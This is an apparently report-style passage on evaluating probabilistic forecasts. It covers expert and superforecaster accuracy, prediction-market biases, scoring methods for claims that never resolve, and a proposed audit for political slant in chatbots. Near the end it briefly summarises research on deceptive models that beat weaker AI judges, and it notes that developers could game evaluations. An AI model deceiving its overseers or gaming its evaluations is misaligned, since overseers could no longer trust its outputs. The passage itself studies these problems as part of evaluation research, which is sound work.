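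In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock analysed about 28,000 predictions made over nearly two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert put a probability on each. He found that the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal probabilities, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

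Whether an expert leaned left or right made almost no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. Tetlock called experts who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The foxes were better calibrated. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views who were making long-range predictions in their own specialty.

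Left-leaning and right-leaning experts can be equally accurate even if both make partisan errors. If each group put probabilities 10 points too high on the outcomes it wanted, the two groups could have identical Brier scores.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics, economics and security. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat four other teams. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 498 closed questions in the project's data.

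The project assigned volunteers at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training, which took about an hour and included advice to start from base rates, improved Brier scores by roughly 10% over the following year. Working in teams also helped. After each season the organisers named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. About 70% kept their rank the next year, whereas most would have dropped back if they had merely been lucky. According to Tetlock, the project's combined forecasts beat those of an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

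Part of that lead came from how the project combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. Suppose several forecasters each give a claim 70%, based on different evidence. Someone who had all their evidence would be more confident than any of them. Squaring the odds, which is one possible strength of push, raises 70% to 84% (odds of 2.33 become 5.44). If the forecasters had all read the same article, 70% would be right and 84% overconfident. The same applies when a developer runs one model many times and averages the answers, because the runs share their evidence.

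Karvetski and colleagues looked for signs of accuracy in forecasters' written explanations. They had a language model score 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, including the use of statistics, oversimplification and political preference. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, but only at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, and it identified weak forecasters better than the very best ones. Human raters did worse. They gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length had almost nothing to do with the accuracy of the forecast. Users who judge a chatbot's percentage by how thorough its reasons look could make the same mistake.

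### Wishful thinking, and whether skill removes it

Donald Granberg and Edward Brent examined surveys from eight American presidential elections between 1952 and 1980 and found that about four times as many voters expected their preferred candidate to win as expected that candidate to lose. Wishful thinking may not explain all of this, since people hear mostly from neighbours who vote as they do, and a few may come to prefer whoever seems likely to win. The errors partly cancel when a survey includes both sides. Andreas Graefe collected 217 American surveys that asked who would win, and the majority was right in 89% of them.

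Expertise doesn't reliably remove partisan bias from forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) cites a study of professional economists by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert. Republican economists forecast higher growth when a Republican was president, and their forecasts were less accurate. A financial stake doesn't always remove the bias either. On the exchange PredictIt in 2016, registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Donald Trump, while registered Republicans placed 58%.

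It is unclear whether superforecasters still make partisan errors, because no one seems to have published their errors broken down by party. Their record in a single election can't settle the question either. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the company compares its forecasters with Polymarket, a large prediction market, on 16 races the day before the midterms. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's 0.101, if the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting continued. These are the four races that contributed most to the superforecasters' lead among those the company describes:

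| Race | Superforecasters, chance of a Democratic win | Polymarket | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | Democrat |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | Democrat |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | Democrat |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | Democrat |

Together these races account for about four-fifths of the lead. In each, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and Democrats did unusually well that year. Either skill or a constant lean of a few points toward Democrats would produce that pattern. To distinguish them, an evaluator would need the same comparison from years when Republicans did well.

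### From a price to a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 62 cents and a trader thinks the event is 70% likely, buying one has an expected profit of 8 cents. Such purchases raise the price until no one sees a bargain. People usually read the resulting price as a probability, such as 70% for a price of 70 cents.

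The economist Charles Manski showed why the price need not equal the traders' average credence, even in theory. Suppose traders stake all their money on whichever side looks better, and those with 60% of the money have a credence of 65% while the rest have a credence of 20%. The price is then 60 cents, because at that price the two groups buy equal numbers of contracts on opposite sides. The average credence, weighted by money, is 47%. If the first group's credence were 95% instead, the average would be 65%, but the price would still be 60 cents. Real traders usually stake less when the price is close to their own estimate, which brings the price and the average closer together.

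Fees leave small errors uncorrected, because nobody can profit by correcting a price that is 1 cent off if the trade costs 2 cents. Traders also overpay for long shots. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange. Cheap contracts paid out far less often than buyers needed to break even, while expensive ones earned a small profit. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, an event priced at 5 cents happens only about 2% of the time, so a chatbot that quoted the price would make a fringe political outcome sound more than twice as likely as it is.

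*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, finds the same pattern in politics, where prices are persistently too close to 50%. But adjusting for this could make forecasts less accurate. Breen's *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub* (2026) reports that Kalshi cites a Washington Post count of 2026 primaries in which candidates priced between 70% and 80% won 75% of the time. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined 645 primaries and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than their prices implied, so by that count the prices were too far from 50%.

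Delay lowers the price of likely claims. At 5% interest, a claim with a 95% chance of paying $1 in two years is worth

0.95 / 1.05² ≈ 0.86,

or about 86 cents today. The opposite contract, with a 5% chance, is worth about 4.5 cents. Someone with a credence of 95% would therefore buy the first contract only below 86 cents, and bet against it only if its price were above 95.5 cents. Anywhere in between, that person has no profitable trade, so the price can stay nearly 10 points too low without anyone correcting it. Exchanges that pay interest on stakes reduce the problem.

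The price also depends on who rules on the outcome. In 2025 Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in an outfit that many news organisations called a suit, but holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on disputed outcomes, settled the market as "no". Before a vote like this, the price reflects how traders expect the voters to decide, which on a politically charged claim could differ a lot from the probability that the claim is true.

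### Thin markets, large bets and partisan traders

Most political prediction markets attract little money, even though total betting runs into the billions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races in August. In 87% of them, less than $10,000 had been bet, so a modest bet could move the odds. Ten accounts generated 17% of the congressional volume on Polymarket.

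Someone could bet heavily on a candidate to make them look like a winner, and a price chart wouldn't show whether the buyer had good information or wanted publicity. On the exchange Intrade in 2012, one trader bet heavily on Mitt Romney in the last weeks of the campaign and lost millions of dollars, for reasons nobody has established. In 2024 a single trader bet more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who had studied the Intrade case, said he suspected manipulation but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's in the last month, but Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that difference came from this one trader.

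Partisan traders don't necessarily bias prices, because the price depends on who trades the most money. Crane and Strumpf analysed 2024 election trading records supplied by Kalshi. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30. Those who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets did not correlate with how their home areas voted.

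This supports the idea that a small group of profit-seekers sets the price and corrects everyone else's wishful thinking. The evidence on the traders' politics is indirect, though, because the records give a trader's postal area but not party, and young men who bet on elections may vote differently from their neighbours. PredictIt's records do include party and show the 22-point gap in 2016. That gap also fits Crane and Strumpf's account, because PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract, which stopped profit-seekers from dominating.

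The better evidence on directional error covers many elections. Crane and Strumpf cite a study by Zitzewitz of returns on election bets from 1880 to 2025. The study found no sign that left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced.

### Accuracy in 2024

The markets became famous for giving Trump better odds than the polling models did. These are Crane and Strumpf's figures for the national race, from 7 October to election day:

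| Forecaster | Average chance of a Trump win | Average daily Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 |
| Three poll-based models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 |

The ranking by Brier score is the same as the ranking by how likely each forecaster thought a Trump win was. The thirty daily scores provide limited evidence because they all measure the same outcome, and a forecaster who had said 100% every day would have had a perfect score. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so those results add less independent evidence than seven unrelated races would. Across nineteen Senate races, Kalshi and Polymarket scored 0.090, almost the same as the FiveThirtyEight polling model's 0.094.

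FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi in 24 contests for the House of Representatives, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi had opened those markets six days before the election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf suspect that too little money was at stake to draw in skilled traders, but acknowledge that the sample is too small to distinguish this from chance.

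Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* reached a less favorable conclusion from more than 2,500 markets on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the campaign. PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome 93% of the time, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But the exchanges listed different questions, and Polymarket had many novelty markets, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, which traders were worst at predicting. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly after Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, though PredictIt remained ahead. Clinton and Huang also found that heavily traded markets were no more accurate than thinly traded ones on the same type of question, which counts against Crane and Strumpf's explanation of the House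 results.

PredictIt ranks first in one study and last among the markets in the other because the studies measure different things. Clinton and Huang counted how often the favoured outcome happened, across every question an exchange chose to list, so a correct favourite counted the same whether its price was 51% or 99%. Crane and Strumpf scored the probabilities themselves, but on far fewer contests. Neither result shows that one exchange's prices are generally the best to quote.

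Prices on the same exchange could also be inconsistent. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1, so traders could have profited from the discrepancy without knowing anything about politics. Prices on different exchanges aren't independent either. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms and found that nearly 85% of the new information in prices appeared first on Polymarket or Betfair, a British betting exchange. When a chatbot cites five platforms that agree, their prices may mostly reflect information from those two.

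### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms gave evaluators hundreds of races at once. This is how often Kalshi's favourite won, according to WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026), which published its count when Mississippi's Senate race was still undecided:

| | Three months before | One week before | One day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate (34 races) | 30 | 31 | 32 |
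| Governors (34 races) | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| House (409 races) | 384 | 391 | 395 |

The favourites on the day before the election won 460 of 477 races, or 96%. In The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, Joshua Clinton explains that such totals can mislead because most races aren't competitive. If, hypothetically, 350 of the House races were safe seats, the favourites won 45 of the other 59 House races, or 76%. A count of correct favourites also doesn't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

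Three months before the election, Kalshi favoured the wrong candidate in four Senate races (Iowa, Kansas, Texas and South Carolina), each time a Republican. This looks like directional error, but a single national swing can tip many close races the same way. The polls, which bettors read, missed by about 5 points nationally and underestimated Democrats. In South Carolina the markets still gave the Republican a 70% chance late on election day, and she lost, though a single miss like this shows little about their calibration.

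The polling models did slightly better than the markets on who would control the Senate in 2026. On election day the models gave Democrats an 80.2% chance and the markets gave 77.3%, and the gap had averaged about 7 points since September, according to Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026). When Kalshi's chief executive claimed victory over the elites, the forecaster Nate Silver said that the better models were more confident than the markets and "got there more quickly" (Boniello, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, 2026). Kalshi says that its election-morning prices were 75% more accurate than polling models in close races. The markets were closer on the presidency in 2024, so each source has one national result in its favor. A chatbot therefore has no good reason to prefer either, and could report both forecasts.

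The 2026 midterms were the first since Kalshi and Polymarket gained approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator. The CFTC had tried to stop Kalshi from listing election contracts, but it dropped its appeal in 2025. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) notes that the rule the agency proposed in June 2026 leaves elections out of its definition of prohibited gaming. Most of the industry's remaining legal disputes concern sports.

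### Why markets rarely price causes

Few contested empirical claims have a prediction market. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections at more than 80% of Polymarket's. A contract needs a date and a rule for settling it. An exchange could list "Will the CIA say by 2028 that COVID-19 came from an animal?", but the price would reflect the probability of that announcement, not of an animal origin.

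Conditional markets seem to offer a way to estimate the effects of policies. An exchange opens one market on what will happen if a policy is adopted and another on what will happen if it isn't, and refunds all bets in the market whose condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies by comparing the prices in the two markets. As with conditional forecasts about the minimum wage, the difficulty is that a decision to adopt a policy is itself evidence about the situation.

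Suppose a city council may hire more police. There is a 50% chance that a crime wave is coming, and the council has good information about it. It will hire with a probability of 80% if a wave is coming and 20% if not. Without the new officers, crime has a 70% chance of rising in a wave and 20% otherwise. The officers cut both chances by 10 points. (All of these figures are invented.) If the council hires, a wave is 80% likely, so the chance that crime rises is

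0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

If it doesn't hire, a wave is only 20% likely, and the chance is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

Well-informed traders would set the prices at 50 and 30 cents. A chatbot that compared them would tell users that hiring police raises the chance of more crime by 20 points, when it actually lowers it by 10. The prices are correct as predictions, but the user asked what hiring police causes.

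If a coin toss decided whether to hire, the decision would carry no information about a coming wave, and the prices would be 35 and 45 cents, a difference that matches the true effect. Councils are unlikely to agree to this. A compromise is to let a lottery decide in, say, one case in twenty and refund every bet in the rest. But traders would then have little reason to do careful research, since they would usually get their money back.

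### What a model can take from them

Market prices are most useful to a chatbot for disputed claims about the near future, such as whether inflation will be above 3% at the end of the year. Crane and Strumpf cite research in which Kalshi's prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as Bloomberg's survey of economists. A user who asks such a question would benefit from seeing the price, its date, and the amount traded.

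But a model that only repeats the market price adds no information, and the baseline models on ForecastBench that improved so much when given market prices may have done little more than repeat them. Repeating the price could even make the market less accurate. Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents, and a trader asks a chatbot, which repeats the price and answers 60%. If the trader starts from even odds and treats the price and the answer as independent estimates, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. The trader buys, the price goes up, and the chatbot repeats the higher figure to the next person who asks, although nobody has learned anything new.

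A developer can prevent this by having the model make its estimate before it looks up the price, and then report the two separately. When they differ, the reasons for the difference may be more useful to the reader than either number. Keeping them separate also lets evaluators score the model's own estimate once the outcome is known.

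## Checking probabilities on questions that resolve late or never

An evaluator can score a model's election forecasts after the election. Many contested claims, including those about the effects of a minimum wage rise or the origin of COVID-19, have no set date for an answer and no agreed judge. Evaluators can't calculate a Brier score without an outcome, so they need substitutes, all of which forecasters or developers can game.

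### Nearby questions that do resolve

The simplest substitute is to score the model on related claims that resolve by a known date. A model that gives 35% to "the rise to $15 cut youth employment by at least 1%" can also forecast the state's next employment figures or the result of a registered study. The evaluator calculates an ordinary Brier score for those forecasts and assumes the model's skill carries over to the original claim.

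A registered study is the better choice because its result is evidence about the claim itself. Suppose the model gives the study a 60% chance of reporting job losses if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Its forecast for the study should be

0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.34.

But a model with a credence of only 10% in the claim, and chances of 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, would also forecast 34%. Both models would get the same score from the study's result, although they disagree widely about the wage rise.

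*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes waiting for open questions to resolve as the gold standard. A faster method, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), is to backtest the model on events that happened after its training data ends. If the model can search, however, wrongly dated documents can still leak the answers. A developer can also improve the score by choosing questions that are nearly settled or by having the model copy published human forecasts.

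Evaluators don't have to check every claim. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. This works only if the forecaster can't tell which claims will be checked. If only claims about data releases ever resolve, a developer can tune the model on those and neglect the rest.

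### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with the forecast of a second skilled group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into groups that can't communicate, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly can do no better than submit their own best estimate of the truth.

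A June 2021 experiment tested the idea on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, including ones about COVID-19 cases and oil prices. It randomly assigned each of 1,284 online participants to one of three kinds of prize.

| Prize depended on | Median error (standardised, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the real outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' predictions | −0.52 |
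| Chance (control group) | −0.34 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be chance (p = 0.40), though the participants scored on real outcomes did slightly better when the comparison covered their full ranges (p = 0.03). Lehmann objects that the test wasn't truly reciprocal. The participants were predicting superforecasters, whose prizes depended on the outcomes, and may have treated them as a proxy for the truth. Two ordinary groups predicting each other might behave differently.

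A second study did have two teams predict each other's estimates. In the summer of 2020, each team of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders were effective, although the orders they examined were often less strict.

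Groups can game the method by settling on an easy answer, such as the first figure in a web search, and friends on opposite teams can coordinate. A forecaster may also ignore good information that the other team probably lacks. Seven of 19 participants who completed a survey after the second study said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On political claims, forecasters who expect the other group to lean left have a reason to move their own answers to the left. Karger and colleagues rely on good track records to prevent this, but an evaluator should also balance the groups politically. A developer could still train a model to imitate the reference group, including its mistakes.

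### Answers that are more common than people expect

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers even from people who think they are in the minority. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer *k*, *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y*ⱼ is the respondent's own prediction of the share that gave answer *j*. The first term is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions of the group's answers and is zero for a perfect prediction.

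Suppose 100 economists say whether a wage rise cut jobs. The 40 who say yes predict that 50% of the group will agree with them, while the 60 who say no predict that only 20% will say yes. (The figures are invented.)

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean prediction | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 29% | +0.33 | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| No | 60% | 66% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

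"Yes" gets a larger reward, even though fewer people chose it, because the group underestimated how common it was. In theory, this rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who sincerely answers yes will therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people answer yes.

The theory requires a large group whose members would have the same expectations if they set aside their own opinions. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which an honest answer earns 0.191 and a false one −0.243 when the group is very large. With three people, the honest answer earns −0.450 and the false one 0.298. The paper offers a version that works for groups as small as three, but only for questions with two possible answers. Prelec's version takes categories instead of percentages, so an evaluator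 would have to ask for a band, such as "above 70%".

The assumption of shared expectations is less plausible in politics, because Democrats and Republicans may start with very different ideas of what economists think. Members of a party could also coordinate on one answer. That answer would then be more common than people expecting honest replies had predicted, and the method would reward those who gave it.

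Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty without a known outcome and found the evidence from experiments with people sparse and generally weak. Most tests of the truth serum just told participants that honesty would maximise their pay, which makes people somewhat more honest whatever formula sets the pay. In one test of a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee answered more truthfully.

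### A stand-in for the truth

Surrogate scoring starts with many forecasters' probabilities on many questions. As *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains, the evaluator uses them to construct a provisional verdict on each claim, estimates how often those verdicts are wrong, and corrects the scores for the errors. Let *e*₀ be the chance that a false claim gets the verdict "true", and *e*₁ the chance that a true claim gets the verdict "false". If a forecast would score *S*₁ on a true claim and *S*₀ on a false one, the corrected scores are

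verdict "true": [(1 − *e*₀)*S*₁ − *e*₁*S*₀] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

verdict "false": [(1 − *e*₁)*S*₀ − *e*₀*S*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. If the evaluator's labels are wrong for 20% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the corrected scores are −0.043 for a claim labeled true and 0.623 for a claim labeled false. A true claim gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so the average is 0.09, the same score the forecast would get if the evaluator knew the answer.

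The correction fails if the peers share a slant that the evaluator hasn't measured. Suppose they lean left, and false left-friendly claims get the verdict "true" 40% of the time, but the evaluator assumes 20%. A forecast of 70% on those claims would then score 0.36 on average instead of 0.49, so a model that overrated them would be penalized too little. Forecasters who copied one another would produce the same problem. *Replication Markets* (2020), which used surrogate scoring to judge confidence in scientific claims, cautions that without the true outcomes it can't say much about whether it found the best experts.

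### Probabilities that contradict one another

Coherence checks need only the model's own answers to logically related claims. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against a model. If a model gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can sell it both contracts for a total of $1.20 and will never have to pay out more than $1. When a model gives *p* to a claim and *q* to its negation, their measure is

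−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

The score is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for answers of 50% and 60%, and Paleka and colleagues used that score as the threshold for failure. The answers of 35% and 77% in the earlier minimum wage example score 0.018, so they would fail.

Across the 2024 models in the study, some checks tracked accuracy much better than others. One check tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of models was small, and stronger models may be better at both logic and forecasting.

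A model that always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the model became more consistent on the checks they targeted but not reliably more accurate. A politically slanted model can also pass the negation check. If it puts every left-friendly claim 20 points too high and its negation 20 points too low, the two probabilities still add up to 100%.

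### Judges whom both sides accept

The Rootclaim debate used another substitute for a known outcome, the verdict of judges both sides had agreed on. A panel used for an audit would need a precise claim, evidence from each side, a deadline and a voting rule fixed in advance. Its verdict would then serve as the outcome in the Brier score.

Each side will try to appoint sympathetic judges, and a developer could train a model to predict the panel's preferences. It would help to let each side strike names from a list of candidates, and to require that any verdict have votes from judges nominated by both sides. But requiring votes from both sides leaves the most divisive claims unresolved, and a good score on the other claims may be weak evidence of how well calibrated the model is on the divisive ones.

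AI systems could do some of the judging. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) has models decide the outcomes of Kalshi questions that have already resolved, and treats this as closer to fact-checking than to forecasting. This approach is better suited to checking whether recorded murders fell than to checking why they fell. An AI judge may also share the slant of the model it is judging.

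### How many claims a test needs

If a model's 70% claims are perfectly calibrated and independent, the share of *n* claims that prove true has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). With 84 resolved claims, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so any result from about 60% to 80% would be consistent with good calibration. Cutting the standard error to 2.5 points requires 336 claims.

Detecting directional error requires checking each side's claims separately, which takes even more claims. Splitting the 84 claims evenly leaves 42 per side, and the difference between the sides' shares of true claims has a standard error of 10 points. If 65% of the left-friendly claims and 75% of the right-friendly ones proved true, the gap could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 330 claims per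 side.

That would be impractical for every probability group, but a test for directional error can combine the groups. The evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from each stated probability and averages the differences for each side. If the claims are spread evenly over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, about 270 claims per side are enough.

Related claims provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the 84 claims come in 12 sets of seven, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same set, perhaps because one recession would affect them all. They then provide only as much information as 30 independent claims, and the standard error rises from 5 points to 8.4.

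### Who should choose and label the claims

A developer that chose the claims could leave out topics on which its model is slanted. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested models on 150 questions divided equally among categories, but balance by topic doesn't guarantee political balance. People from each camp should therefore nominate half the claims, and an independent auditor should draw the final sample at random.

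Both camps should then label every claim by which side would be pleased if it proved true, before anyone sees the model's answers. The auditor can report claims with disputed labels separately. Labels depend on wording, since "the rise cut jobs" is right-friendly and "the rise did not cut jobs" is left-friendly. Including both versions would balance the list without adding information, because one outcome settles both. The auditor should instead count each pair once and choose at random which version goes into the main test. Without the random choice, a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked could appear to have a political slant.

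### An audit built from these parts

An audit could work as follows:

1. The auditor draws equal numbers of left-friendly and right-friendly claims. Some have dates, and others are causal or historical claims that may never resolve.
2. Before testing, the auditor publishes a resolution rule for each claim, naming the source and the deadline. The rule also says whether later revisions count, since revised FBI data reversed the direction of two crime trends.
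3. The auditor asks for each probability in several fresh chats, along with the probabilities of the negation and of related claims. An outside archive stores the answers with the date, prompts and model version, because developers withdraw old models.
4. As claims resolve, the auditor calculates Brier scores and average errors for each side. For the other claims, a politically balanced panel publishes its own probability every year, based on the latest evidence.
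5. The auditor rescores the original answers against the new outcomes and panel figures, without letting the developer replace any of them.

When an answer is rescored, its expected Brier score can improve even though the gap between the model and the panel has grown. Suppose the model gave 35% to a claim, and the panel's probability is 40% in the first year but 15% after new studies appear. If the panel is right each time, the model's expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.17, while the gap grows from 5 points to 20. The score improves only because the claim has become less uncertain. The auditor should instead report the squared distance from the panel, which rises from 0.0025 to 0.04. A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean the original answer was poor, because 35% may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

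The audit should never combine these results into one grade. Only resolved claims allow a model's probabilities to be checked against what happened. The other methods compare them with people's judgments, other forecasts or the model's own answers, so they cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If economists were wrong about the minimum wage, a model that shared their mistake could match the panel and pass every coherence check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise propose predicting other forecasters' judgments as a supplement to accuracy scores.

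### Trials on language models

Researchers have tried several of these parts on language models, mostly outside politics. Vivalt's test against new economics studies is the best example of using nearby questions. On coherence, Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. Imel and Qi have since found large contradictions in small open models. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so evaluators can eventually compare coherence with accuracy over several years.

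Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's formula to train a small open model, SmolLM3-3B. They sampled 64 answers to each true-or-false question and treated them as coming from 64 respondents. On general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers worked about equally well. But the formula rewards a model for reporting its own belief, whether or not that belief is true, and would give the same reward if the model reversed every answer. In two other runs, learning stopped because the answers became unanimous, which earns no reward.

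*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. Training on this score restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, which is a reason not to let a small model judge an audit alone. The method's guarantee of honesty assumes that the models share expectations, or that the pool of models is large and varied. Models trained on much the same text may not be varied enough to expose a political slant they share.

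No one appears to have published reciprocal or surrogate scores for language models on contested political claims, or a full audit with stored credences and equal numbers of claims from each side.

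## What the public understands from a probability, and whether it costs trust

A chatbot could pass every part of such an audit and still mislead people who misread its numbers. The best evidence on how people interpret political probabilities comes from election forecasts, because news sites have published candidates' chances of winning for years and researchers have tested how readers understand them.

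### A chance of winning mistaken for a share of the vote

Forecasters can present the same polls in two ways. They can say that a candidate will get about 52% of the vote, or they can give the chance that she will get more than half. If her expected share is *μ* and the forecast has a standard deviation of *σ* points, her chance of winning a two-way race is

Φ((*μ* − 50) / *σ*),

where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With an expected share of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points, she is one standard deviation above 50%, so her chance is 84%. The first number suggests a close race and the second a comfortable lead, but they describe the same forecast.

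Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some people saw the expected vote share of a candidate who shared their views, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. These are the average answers to the most favourable forecast:

| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
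|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% forecast expected a landslide, yet they put the candidate's chance of winning below 87%. The forecaster Nate Silver argued that the experiment therefore showed underconfidence, the opposite of what Westwood and colleagues claimed. The table supports Silver on the chance of winning and Westwood and colleagues on the margin. People who saw the vote share estimated the margin almost correctly but gave a strong favourite only a slightly better than even chance of winning.

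Some people seem not to have distinguished the vote share from the chance of winning. Across the experiment, 38% gave the same number for both. Part of this is harmless, since 17% answered 50% to both. But among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within 1 point of it, while only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave a chance of winning that close to it. Showing both numbers cut the share of identical answers from 40% to 34%.

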